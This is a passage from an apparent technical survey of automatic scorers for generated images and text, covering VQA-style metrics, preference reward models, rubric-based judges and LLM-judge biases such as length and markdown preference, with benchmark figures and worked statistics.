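This procedure probably favours Soft-TIFA somewhat, because the raters judged images atom by atom, nearly as the scorer does. Raters who gave one overall verdict might have agreed more with VQAScore. That possibility is worth taking seriously because Wiles and colleagues found that the way raters were questioned changed which scorer did well.

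### Questions that miss part of the prompt

An image can break a requirement and still get a perfect score if no question covers that requirement, and a better vision-language model would not help. TIFA's filter cannot find such gaps because it checks only the questions that exist, and it may create one by dropping a valid question. Kamath and colleagues name incomplete coverage as a weakness of TIFA on complex prompts. In DSG's own tests on 160 prompts, an automatic check found that its questions covered 96% of the facts that people had listed.

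Even when every fact has a question, splitting the prompt can also lose the connections between facts, reducing it to something like a bag of words. For "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily", Lin and colleagues found that DSG generated the questions "is the someone happy?" and "is there another person?". A picture with the two moods swapped passes both, because it also contains a happy person and another person.

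Lin and colleagues ran TIFA, DSG and VQAScore on Winoground with the same vision-language models. With LLaVA-1.5, TIFA and DSG both had a group score of 15.5, and VQAScore had 29.8. With CLIP-FlanT5, TIFA scored 16.0, DSG 9.8 and VQAScore 46.0. Random guessing scores 16.7. Ties may explain part of TIFA and DSG's poor results, since Winoground counts a tie as a failure and a scorer that counts yes/no answers often gives both captions the same score.

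Splitting the prompt helped on GenEval 2, where prompts combine objects, colours and counts in a fixed pattern, so a template can write exact questions. Winoground's captions are ordinary sentences, which the language models of 2023 often split badly. This difference may explain why the two sets of results seem to contradict each other. Newer language models probably write better questions, but good performance on templated prompts is weak evidence of good performance on free text.

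Some parts of a prompt cannot be turned into good questions. Prompts by real users often contain phrases such as "highly detailed" or "8k". Cho and colleagues found that people disagree with one another about such details, and nobody can tell by looking whether an image is "8k". PaLI answered yes to about 90% of the questions on these prompts, while people answered yes to 44% to 49%.

### Wrong answers about counts, actions and positions

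Good questions still need correct answers. In the study by Cho and colleagues, PaLI's agreement with people depended heavily on what the question was about:

| Subject of the question | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Colours | 83.6% |
| Whole objects | 82.6% |
| Spatial relations | 78.3% |
| Actions | 70.3% |
| Counts | 67.4% |
| Written text | 13.7% |

PaLI is an old model, and the individual figures are a poor guide to current ones, but relations between objects are still a weakness. On GenEval 2's questions about verbs, such as whether one animal is chasing another, Soft-TIFA with Qwen3-VL gave four recent generators an average score of 31.4, while people gave them 65.0. A generator that learned to draw such actions convincingly would therefore get little credit for it. Soft-TIFA's scores for the other skills were much closer to the human ones.

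Disagreements about positions may partly reflect different conventions for judging them. In their study of the original GenEval, Kamath and colleagues told raters to judge left and right from the viewer's side, and to accept "above" if it was true either in the scene or on the flat picture. The scorer's question "Are the bicycles in front of the cows?" includes no such instructions.

A common way of estimating the vision-language model's errors is to check only the answers that lowered an image's score. Hu and colleagues did this for TIFA by asking people the same questions, and found that the model was at fault in less than 25% of cases. That figure leaves out cases where the model wrongly gave the expected answer, which raised the score.

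A VQA model's wrong answers can raise an image's score more often than they lower it. Across all of Cho and colleagues' prompts, three generators scored between 80.5% and 83.9% when PaLI answered the questions, but between 59.1% and 66.2% when people did. On the prompts about counting, the scores were around 72% with PaLI and 47% with people.

### Answers of "yes" without support in the image

A vision-language model contains a language model, which has learned which things usually occur together. When asked whether the man in a wetsuit is surfing, it may answer "yes" because men in wetsuits usually surf, even if the image shows him doing something else. This error is hard to notice on ordinary prompts because the likely answer is usually correct.

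In several tests, VQA models were biased towards answering "yes". Lin and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to 80% of the DSG questions on Winoground whose correct answer was "no". For the prompt "a car playing soccer", the model Cho and colleagues tested answered that there was no car but that the car was playing soccer. When asked whether an image contained particular words, PaLI almost always answered "yes" if the image had any writing, which explains the very low agreement on text.

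None of this proves that the models relied on likely scenes. They may have recognized the image's contents poorly, or been trained on data with more "yes" answers than "no". A simple test is to ask the same question about a blank image. If the probability of "yes" stays high, most of it comes from the question. Another test is to use prompts that describe unlikely scenes, such as "a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo" from GenEval 2. A model that relies on likely scenes should lean towards "no" on these prompts, so good results on GenEval 2 may understate how often a scorer wrongly answers "yes" to everyday ones.

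A bias towards "yes" is especially harmful in best-of-N selection. If a generator usually draws the wrong number of dogs and the verifier accepts most wrong counts, the images that pass will mostly be wrong. Someone can also exploit the bias by altering an image until the model outputs "yes".

### Probabilities that are hard to combine

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that answers with a probability of 0.9 are correct 90% of the time. Kasaei and colleagues found that the scores of all five VQA-style scorers they tested clustered near 1.0. This makes it hard to choose between good candidates, since the difference between 0.994 and 0.997 may mean nothing.

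AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so VQAScore can achieve a high AUROC even if its probabilities are badly calibrated. Poor calibration affects Soft-TIFA more, because it combines probabilities from different questions, and one question may produce far more extreme values than another.

In an example from Kamath and colleagues, "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows", Qwen3-VL gave the two expected counts probabilities of 0.00000008 and 0.00000005, and gave each of the other five atoms 0.99. The arithmetic mean is 0.71 and the geometric mean is 0.01. If the model had given each count 0.01, it would have rejected them just as clearly, but the geometric mean would have been 0.27. The geometric mean depends on how extreme the rejection is, and there is little reason to take a probability of one in twenty million literally.

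A benchmark's average geometric score should not be read as the percentage of correct images, because it was too high for all eight generators. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the average was 44.6, while people judged 31.0% of the images correct. The average arithmetic score was much closer to the percentage of correct atoms. For the same generator, it was 82.8, and 84.4% of the atoms were correct.

GPT-4o is a closed model, and Kamath and colleagues note that it is unclear exactly what its output probabilities represent, which may have affected its results.

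### How far they improve on CLIPScore

The researchers who proposed VQA-style scorers all found them better than CLIPScore. Hu and colleagues collected human ratings of 800 images and reported that the ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.60 with TIFA and 0.33 with CLIPScore. On three sets of human-labeled images, Lin and colleagues measured AUROCs of 77% to 85% for VQAScore with CLIP-FlanT5, and 49% to 64% for CLIPScore. In *GenAI-Bench* (2024), choosing the image with the highest VQAScore from nine improved human ratings more than choosing by any other scorer tested.

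The size of TIFA's advantage is less certain. Cho and colleagues repeated the comparison with CLIPScore on the same prompts and five generators, but with new raters. With the same vision-language model, TIFA's correlation with the ratings was 0.35, and CLIPScore's was 0.28. TIFA's lead shrank from 0.27 to 0.08.

In *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?*, Saxon, Jahara and colleagues (2024) tried to do without ratings. Their test, T2IScoreScore, has 165 prompts, each with a set of images arranged by how many mistakes they contain. For "a Christmas tree with lights and a teddy bear", some images show everything, others lack the bear or the lights, and others have further errors. A good scorer should give lower scores to images with more mistakes. The researchers measured this with a rank correlation, where 100 is perfect.

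CLIPScore averaged 71.4. Depending on the vision-language model, TIFA ranged from 38.7 to 77.9 and DSG from 29.5 to 79.6, so the choice of model mattered more than the choice between TIFA and DSG. On mistakes that generators had made on their own, rather than ones the researchers had arranged, CLIPScore scored 69.3. The best VQA-style result on these mistakes was 73.0, from DSG with GPT-4V, while several combinations of DSG with smaller models scored below 63.

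Saxon and colleagues also measured how clearly a scorer separates images with different mistakes. CLIPScore got 90.7, ahead of every version of TIFA, which got 67.2 to 85.0. That result deserves less weight because the measure compares the distributions of scores in two groups of images and ignores which group scores higher. The groups are also small, about three images on average, and two groups of three random numbers would get 57 out of 100. A scorer whose values are all different has an advantage over one that often gives equal scores, even if the differences are noise. The main results also don't include VQAScore, which doesn't have this problem with ties.

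The comparison by Kasaei and colleagues in 2025 did include it. Six of its twelve scorers had the highest correlation with human ratings on at least one of the eight kinds of prompt:

| Kind of prompt | Best scorer | Its correlation | VQAScore | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | DA Score | 0.772 | 0.678 | 0.282 |
| Shape | ImageReward | 0.520 | 0.405 | 0.291 |
| Texture | ImageReward | 0.734 | 0.701 | 0.535 |
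| Position, two dimensions | VQAScore | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.369 |
| Position, three dimensions | DSG | 0.427 | 0.339 | 0.315 |
| Non-spatial relations | HPS | 0.535 | 0.495 | 0.439 |
| Counts | TIFA | 0.526 | 0.473 | 0.223 |
| Complex prompts | VQAScore | 0.638 | 0.638 | 0.276 |

DA Score, another VQA-style scorer, uses questions to check whether each object has the right attributes. ImageReward and HPS were trained on human choices between images and do not use questions.

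VQAScore beat CLIPScore on every kind of prompt, though only slightly on three-dimensional positions. TIFA did worse than CLIPScore on four of the eight kinds, including both kinds of position. So the evidence for replacing CLIPScore with VQAScore is stronger than the evidence for VQA-style scorers in general. With roughly 300 images per category, differences of a few hundredths could be chance. HPS's lead on non-spatial relations is that small, but DA Score's lead on colour is larger.

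All the images in this comparison came from generators of the Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2 era, which often left objects out or mixed up colours. Those mistakes are easy for a scorer to detect. Newer generators make fewer of them, and VQAScore's agreement with people can drop on images from generators newer than its vision-language model. None of the twelve scorers worked well on prompts about depth, such as "a ball behind a box", where the best correlation was only 0.43.

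## Scorers trained on human preferences between images

CLIPScore and VQAScore measure how well an image matches its prompt. A preference scorer predicts which of two images for the same prompt people would choose, whatever their reasons. Researchers train it on many such choices, and it gives each image a single number.

### From choices to scores

A record of choices shows which image somebody preferred, but not by how much. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, turns such records into scores. It gives each image $y$ for a prompt $x$ a score $r(x, y)$ and assumes that people choose an image with a probability proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$. For two images,

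$$P(y_1 \text{ over } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}.$$

The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of $d$ gives a probability of $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$, which is 50% for a gap of 0, 73% for 1, 88% for 2 and 95% for 3.

Training looks for the network that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is the product of the individual probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign gives a loss to minimise. With $y_w$ for the chosen image, $y_l$ for the rejected one and $M$ pairs,

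$$L = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r(x_i, y_{l,i})\big).$$

Suppose a scorer gives two images 1.4 and 0.4. The gap is 1, so the scorer predicts that 73% of people would choose the first image. If the annotator chose the first, the loss for this pair is $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31. If the annotator chose the second, the loss is 1.31, and training changes the scores more.

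Some preference data includes rankings or ties as well as choices between two images. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had annotators rank four to nine images per prompt, then split each ranking into pairs and left out the ties. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) kept the ties and trained their scorer, PickScore, to predict a 50% preference for each tied image. PickScore multiplies the cosine between the image and prompt vectors by CLIP's temperature factor. If that factor is 100, a 0.01 difference in cosine between two images gives a predicted preference of 73% for the one with the higher cosine.

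### Why averages across prompts need care

Adding 5 to the score of every image for one prompt doesn't change the differences between their scores, so the loss stays the same. Training therefore doesn't determine whether a score of 0.8 for "a cat" means the same as 0.8 for "a crowded market at dusk". A single threshold for all prompts, such as "keep every image above 0.5", may discard good images for one prompt and keep bad ones for another.

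Comparisons between generators are safer if both use the same prompts, because anything the scorer adds for a prompt then affects both averages equally. But a few prompts with very large gaps between the two generators' scores can still determine which has the higher average. The training data put no upper limit on these gaps, because when everybody prefers the same image in a pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows. Counting the prompts on which each generator scores higher avoids this problem.

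Xu and colleagues' average ImageReward scores for several generators show how much the prompts matter. On prompts by real users, Openjourney averaged 0.26 and DALL-E 2 averaged 0.21. On captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, they averaged −0.05 and 0.54. The two sets of scores have no common zero, so Openjourney's lower score on MS-COCO doesn't show that its images were worse there. The change of order is more informative, since both generators used the same prompts within each set. DALL-E 2 may be better at everyday scenes, but Xu and colleagues also standardised the MS-COCO images at 256 by 256 pixels, which could have affected the result.

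### Five scorers and their training data

Most preference scorers use a loss of this kind, but they differ in their networks and in the judgments they learn from. Wu, Hao and colleagues trained HPSv2 in *Human Preference Score v2* (2023). The table's details about the newer HPSv3 and UnifiedReward come mainly from *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026).

| Scorer | Network | Source of the judgments | What the judgments reflect |
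|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | BLIP | 137,000 pairs from trained annotators | Realism and harmlessness first, then match with the prompt |
| PickScore | CLIP-H | 584,000 pairs from users of a web app | Whichever image the user preferred |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 798,000 pairs from hired annotators | Overall preference |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | About 1 million pairs | Beauty and match with the prompt |
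| UnifiedReward | A vision-language model | Another vision-language model's verdicts | Several qualities combined |

PickScore and HPSv2 keep CLIP's separate encoders for image and text, so they probably share some of its trouble with word order and relations. ImageReward is built on BLIP instead, and combines image and text information inside the network before it computes a score. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the BLIP version of ImageReward predicted 65.1% of preferences correctly, and a CLIP version predicted 63.0%. Doubling the number of training prompts from 4,000 to 8,000 raised the BLIP version's accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

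The number of pairs in HPSv2 overstates how many independent judgments annotators made. Most of the pairs come from 107,515 rankings of four images each. Each ranking counts as six pairs, but an annotator who ranks A above B and B above C has already placed A above C.

The annotators also differ in what they know. Kirstain and colleagues collected choices from people who had written the prompts and knew what they wanted to see. Wu and colleagues hired 57 people without special training in art to rank images for other people's prompts. Many of those prompts came from DiffusionDB, a public collection in which 28.5% of prompts contain "artstation", the name of an art website. A generator that was not trained on this word cannot respond to it, so Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite the prompts in plain sentences. HPSv2 was therefore trained on clearer prompts than many users write.

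### Beauty or fidelity to the prompt

The instructions given to annotators can determine what a score measures. Xu and colleagues told their annotators that, for most tasks, fidelity and harmlessness matter more than the match with the prompt. Fidelity meant that things have the right form, such as a unicorn with one horn or Spider-Man with two legs. Annotators could still prefer an image that matched the prompt clearly better, but only if it was just slightly worse in the other respects. A scorer that learns these rules is working as intended, but it is a poor choice for checking whether an image shows the number of objects the prompt asked for.

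Kirstain and colleagues asked users only which image they preferred, without giving such rules. When PickScore and CLIP-H disagreed, PickScore often gave the more attractive image the higher score, sometimes even though that image matched the prompt less well. Ban and colleagues give two likely reasons: the question was open-ended, and separate encoders are weak at combining details, which better instructions would not fix.

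Public votes also mix an image's beauty with its fidelity to the prompt. Ban and colleagues compared 11 generators' positions on a public leaderboard of user votes with their results on 310 difficult prompts, which averaged about 430 words. A vision-language model checked each image with about 30 yes/no questions. The generator recraft-v4 ranked 29th on the leaderboard but 4th of the 11 in following prompts, while hunyuan-image-3.0 ranked 15th on the leaderboard but 10th in following prompts.

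Ban and colleagues conclude that votes are a weak guide to fidelity, but their own figures suggest a moderate relationship, with the two rankings correlating at about 0.64. Ordinary users' prompts are also much easier than these, so voters had fewer mistakes to notice. Still, a scorer that predicts votes well can miss errors that matter to someone who needs every detail, and training a generator on such a scorer can make the generator follow prompts less closely.

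### A test with clean and flawed images

Image generators sometimes produce extra limbs, bent tennis rackets or objects that melt into each other. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) tested whether scorers penalise such artefacts. They assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one clean and one flawed image for the same prompt. A scorer earned one point for scoring the clean image higher and half a point for a tie.

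| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |

HPS is HPSv2 here, and Aesthetic Score rates an image's looks without using the prompt.

With 202 pairs, a scorer that guessed at random would get between 0.43 and 0.57 in 95% of tests. HPS is inside that range, so the test gives no evidence that it penalises artefacts. Aesthetic Score and MANIQA, another measure of image quality, are just below the range, with MANIQA at 0.39. Both may respond to something more common in the flawed images, perhaps strong colours or fine detail.

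The small difference between ImageReward and UnifiedReward could easily be due to chance, but the two differ in how often they tie. UnifiedReward gave equal scores to almost half of the pairs. When it scored the two images differently, it was right 78% of the time, compared with 68% for ImageReward. As a verifier, UnifiedReward would often have to choose between a clean and a flawed image at random, but its scores would favor the flawed image less often than ImageReward's would.

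ImageReward's result may be partly due to its training data. Before ranking the images, annotators had to mark problems such as distorted bodies, which they found in about 21% of images. The test doesn't isolate the effect of the training data, because ImageReward and HPS also use different networks.

A set this small can show that a scorer largely ignores artefacts, but it cannot rank scorers that are a few points apart. It also doesn't show how often the problem arises in practice, because the researchers chose the pairs for their contrast. Hong and colleagues' own scorer, ArtifactReward, reached 0.80. They had tuned its question on about 200 clean and flawed images, so the comparison favours it over scorers built for broader tasks.

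### Benchmarks for preference scorers

Researchers often test a preference scorer on pairs held out from its training data. This test is lenient because the held-out pairs come from the same kinds of annotators, prompts and generators as the training pairs. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) reports that HPSv3 was right on 76.9% of pairs from its own collection but on only 60.2% of the text-to-image pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2 (MMRB2).

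MMRB2 is a 2025 benchmark with 4,000 pairs labelled by experts. A quarter of them concern text-to-image generation, and the rest cover other tasks, including image editing. Three studies from 2026 tested scorers on the text-to-image pairs: *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, *RubricRM*, and Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*. Their results, as percentages of pairs, were:

| Scorer | Accuracy on MMRB2 |
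|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 52.6 |
| ImageReward | 53.0–54.0 |
| HPSv2 | 54.6–55.0 |
| PickScore | 57.4–58.6 |
| HPSv3 | 59.4–60.2 |
| UnifiedReward | 57.9–59.8 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 65.5–66.0 |
| UnifiedReward-Flex | 69.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4–75.1 |

UnifiedReward-Think writes out its reasoning before it decides, and UnifiedReward-Flex also adapts its assessment to the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general vision-language model, compared both images at once. With a written list of criteria, it reached 78.9%, the highest result in the three studies.

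The older scorers are sometimes more accurate than general models. *RubricRM* reports that PickScore outperformed GPT-5.4 on GenAI-Bench (70.0% vs. 64.2% accuracy) but did worse on MMRB2 (57.6% vs. 67.5%). Which scorer is better depends on the benchmark's prompts, images and annotators, so a single overall accuracy is a poor basis for choosing one.

### The limit set by disagreement

If people disagree about which image is better, no scorer can match all of their choices. Two of Xu and colleagues' annotators agreed on 65.3% of pairs on average. A scorer can agree with individual annotators more often than that by always picking the image that most people would prefer.

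If two random people agree on 65.3% of pairs, the best possible scorer would match a random person's choice between 65.3% and about 78% of the time, depending on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. The upper figure applies if the same share $m$ of people prefers the more popular image in every pair. Two people then agree with probability $m^2 + (1-m)^2$, which equals 65.3% when $m$ is about 78%, and a scorer that always picked the more popular image would be right 78% of the time. The lower figure applies if everyone agrees on 31% of the pairs and splits evenly on the rest. ImageReward's accuracy of 65.1%, measured on a separate test set, could be close to the limit or well short of it.

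The same reasoning helps to explain why PickScore predicted the choices of Pick-a-Pic's users more accurately than human experts did (70.5% against 68.0%). Kirstain and colleagues call this superhuman, but the experts were the researchers' friends and colleagues, who didn't know what the users had in mind. The lead amounts to about 12 of the 500 test examples. Ties also make the percentages higher than they would be on a plain two-way choice, since guessing scored 56.8% rather than 50%.

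Annotators disagree more when the generators being compared are closer in quality. In Wu and colleagues' test data, annotators agreed 93.1% of the time when they compared images from GLIDE, an older generator, and Stable Diffusion 2.0. They agreed only 62.1% of the time for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and CogView2, which were closer in quality. A scorer tested on pairs of very unequal quality can therefore look much more accurate than it would when comparing two good generators.

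The choice of pairs can raise the ceiling too. HPSv3's accuracy rose from 70.9% on the original GenAI-Bench to 81.0% on the cleaned version, which contains only pairs with unanimous labels, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 73.9% to 84.8%. The ceiling on MMRB2 likewise depends on how firmly its own annotators agreed, so ImageReward's range of 65% to 78% doesn't apply to it.

### Written criteria in place of a single hidden judgment

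To show why an image lost points, several methods from 2026 use a *rubric*, a written list of criteria that a vision-language model applies to the images. They learn the criteria from human choices, so nobody has to guess what people care about.

Kao and colleagues' AutoRubric-T2I learns one list for all prompts. It starts with 256 pairs that people have judged. A vision-language model explains why the chosen image might be better and turns its explanations into general rules. Another such model, the judge, then checks every image against every rule. If $s_j(x,y)$ is its probability of answering "yes" to rule $j$, the image's score is

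$$r(x,y) = \sum_j w_j\, s_j(x,y).$$

The method fits the weights $w_j$ by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty on their total size, which drives the weights of redundant rules to zero. It keeps only rules with positive weights, because a negative weight would make an image lose points for satisfying the rule. It then looks for pairs that the current list ranks incorrectly, asks the model what the list lacks, and repeats the process with the new rules added.

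Suppose the list has two rules. "All requested objects are present" has a weight of 1.5, and "the lighting looks natural" has a weight of 0.8. Image A scores 0.9 and 0.7, and image B scores 0.4 and 0.9. The weighted difference is $1.5 \times 0.5 - 0.8 \times 0.2$, or 0.59, so the scorer predicts that 64% of people would choose A. Anyone who disagrees with the prediction can compare the two terms to see which rule is responsible.

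The small number of pairs is somewhat misleading, because Kao and colleagues used an existing reward model to help select them, favouring pairs with a clear difference and prompts on varied subjects.

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* lets the judge decide how to weigh the criteria it is given. For each labelled pair of images, a vision-language model writes five candidate rubrics that explain the human choice. The method keeps a rubric only if a model applying it makes the same choice, and otherwise revises or discards it. A language model then merges the remaining rubrics into one organised list, which becomes part of the judge's instructions.

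RubricRM writes a new rubric for every prompt. Each criterion has a weight, a description of what every level means, and a score from 0 to 4 for each image. For "three dogs", the rubric might give the count a weight of 0.5, realism 0.3 and looks 0.2. A sharp picture of two dogs with scores of 1, 4 and 4 then gets 2.5, and a blurred picture of three dogs with scores of 4, 2 and 1 gets 2.8. If the weights were 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the sharp picture would win by 3.1 to 2.3. Beauty and fidelity to the prompt can still conflict, but the weights make the trade-off between them visible.

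To train RubricRM, the researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the human choice for each pair of images and had it write a rubric and scores to match that choice. They discarded the examples whose total scores contradicted the human choice. They then trained a smaller model to imitate the rest, and used reinforcement learning to bring its score differences closer to those in the examples.

All three methods improved accuracy on MMRB2:

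| Method | Judge or base model | Without the method | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRubric-T2I | Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.4 | 62.5 |
| AutoRubric-T2I | Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 | 67.7 |
| AutoRubric-T2I | Gemini-3-Flash | 70.8 | 71.4 |
| Auto-Rubric as Reward | Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.6 | 62.7 |
| Auto-Rubric as Reward | GPT-5 | 70.5 | 74.7 |
| Auto-Rubric as Reward | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.1 | 78.9 |
| RubricRM | Qwen3.5-9B | 66.9 | 72.0 |

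How much AutoRubric-T2I improves accuracy depends on the baseline. Kao and colleagues report 62.5% for AutoRubric-T2I and only 26.5% for Qwen3-VL-8B when it rated images one at a time without rules. But they counted ties as wrong, and Qwen3-VL-8B gave equal ratings to about 63% of the pairs. With half a point for each tie, its accuracy was 58.0%. The table uses a fairer baseline, in which the judge sees both images together. AutoRubric-T2I still has a practical advantage over that baseline, because it scores each image separately and doesn't need to compare every pair.

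With Gemini-3-Flash, the gain was only 0.6 points, and it disappeared when the rules came from HPSv3's data instead of PickScore's. RubricRM's gain is hard to attribute to the rubrics alone, because its base model was also trained on about 32,000 pairs. RubricRM still scored below Gemini 3.1 Pro, which generated its training examples and scored 74.4%.

A rubric can also make a judge less sensitive to the order of the images. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* found gaps of 30 to 35 points between judges' preferences when the two images swapped places. Rubrics that a model wrote without human examples barely reduced the gap, but rubrics with human guidance cut it to about 9 or 10 points. That gap is still large enough to justify asking the judge twice, with the images in both orders.

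None of these methods can make up for a judge that miscounts objects or misreads actions, as vision-language models often do. The choice of judge also matters more than the rubric. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, replacing Qwen3-VL-8B with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised accuracy by 17.5 points without any rubric, while adding a rubric raised it by at most 5.1 points on the same pairs. A readable rubric doesn't prove how a model reached its verdict, and *RubricRM* warns against treating its criteria as a guaranteed explanation.

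## How the outputs of language models are scored

Researchers score text mainly with reward models and judges. A *reward model* is like a preference scorer such as PickScore, but it is trained on choices between answers instead of images. A *judge* is a general language model that rates or compares answers according to written instructions. Both can score an answer highly for features that have little to do with its quality, such as its length.

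### What each scorer receives and returns

A reward model receives a prompt and one answer, and returns a number. Developers usually train it with the Bradley-Terry loss, as they do for images, so only differences between scores for the same prompt have a clear meaning. The training data determine what counts as a good answer, and users cannot change that with instructions.

A judge receives instructions, the prompt and at least one answer, sometimes with a correct answer for reference. It returns a rating, a choice ("A", "B" or "tie") or a yes/no verdict. To change what it looks for, users only have to rewrite the instructions. Much of the research on judges uses three benchmarks:

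| Benchmark | Prompts | What the judge does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80, with two turns each | Rates one answer | Average rating from 1 to 10 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | Compares the answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | Compares the answer with one from an older GPT-4 | Win rate |

The win rate is roughly the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the evaluated model's answer to the baseline's.

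### How well current judges agree with people

Language-model judges agree closely with people when their instructions list specific requirements. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) tests AI agents on multi-step tasks. GPT-5.5 and human graders each decided whether the agents' work met each item on a checklist, and they differed on 3.61% of 941 decisions. Two runs of GPT-5.5 differed from each other almost as often, on 3.29%. All the work came from one model, Claude Opus 4.8, and other models may make mistakes that are harder to spot.

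Legal research is harder to grade. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) measured how well AI judges agreed with experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.726 and GPT-5.4 0.715. The researchers still chose GPT-5.4 because its errors were more balanced. It wrongly rejected about 1.3 items for each one it wrongly accepted, while the Gemini and Claude judges wrongly rejected more than three for each one.

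The balance matters because an answer passes that benchmark only if it meets every item on its list. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of the items that an answer meets, and these errors are independent, a perfect answer to a question with a ten-item list passes only about 60% of the time.

Judges agree with people less often on open-ended comparisons. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges from 2024 and 2025 on 400 pairs of MT-Bench answers, and the best setup matched the human label ("A", "B" or "tie") 71.0% of the time. People also disagree with each other on such questions. In figures that Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) collected in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, a single human annotator agreed with the majority of annotators 65.7% of the time on an earlier version of AlpacaEval, and a GPT-4 judge did so 69.2% of the time.

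*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) found that judges agreed with the majority vote of its annotators more than the annotators agreed with one another, but warns that the comparison is uneven. A majority vote removes some individual error, so it is easier to match than another person's opinion, and higher agreement with it does not necessarily make a judge better than people.

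### Preference for longer answers

People also often prefer longer answers. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) notes that in the human votes behind MT-Bench, annotators chose the longer answer in about 70% of usable comparisons. This preference is partly reasonable, because a long answer often contains more. It becomes a problem when a developer can raise a model's score just by making the model write more.

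*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that simply asking a model for more or less detail can change its win rate on AlpacaEval. GPT-4 Turbo has a win rate of 50% by definition, because its own answers are the baseline. Its win rate fell to 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and rose to 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible.

Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. It models the probability that the judge prefers model $m$ to the baseline $b$ on prompt $x$ as

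$$P = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\frac{\Delta}{s} + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big).$$

The first term, $\theta_m - \theta_b$, represents the difference in overall quality between the two models. In the length term, $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of such differences, and $\phi_m$ represents how strongly length affects the verdicts for this model. The function $\tanh$ levels off, so additional length matters less as the difference grows. The last term accounts for prompts that are unusually hard or easy for the baseline. After fitting the formula to the judge's verdicts, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities over all prompts.

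Suppose $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is −0.4, $\phi_m$ is 0.8, the last term is zero, and the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.8 × 0.76, or 0.61. The judge prefers the model's answers 55% of the time, but the corrected win rate is 40%.

With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the three instructions. A GPT-4 version from June 2023 that wrote short answers rose 20 places in the ranking. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for this increase is only suggestive (p = 0.07).

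A developer could game the correction by cutting answers short wherever the model does badly, so that the formula attributes the poor results to length. Dubois and colleagues therefore added a penalty that keeps $\phi_m$ small. Some manipulation remained possible. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that changing only the requested length moved one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29%. The formula also doesn't distinguish padding from useful detail, so it may remove credit that a model deserves for the detail.

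### Preference for markdown

Newer judges differ in how they treat length, but most of those Soumik tested strongly favoured formatted text. He gave them pairs of answers with the same content, so the right verdict was a tie. In one set, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other. In another set, one answer used markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, and the other was plain prose. The figures below are the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other, so 0 means no preference and 1 means the longer or formatted answer always won.

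| Judge | Longer answer | Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The length test had only 50 pairs, so the two negative figures may be due to chance. The judges' choices also depended on more than word count. When the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, all five chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time.

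Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for it might be justified. To check, Soumik had two people compare 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while every model judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The sample is small, but the gap is wide for most judges. AlpacaEval's length correction does not address this preference, though a similar regression could include a term for formatting.

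### The order of the answers

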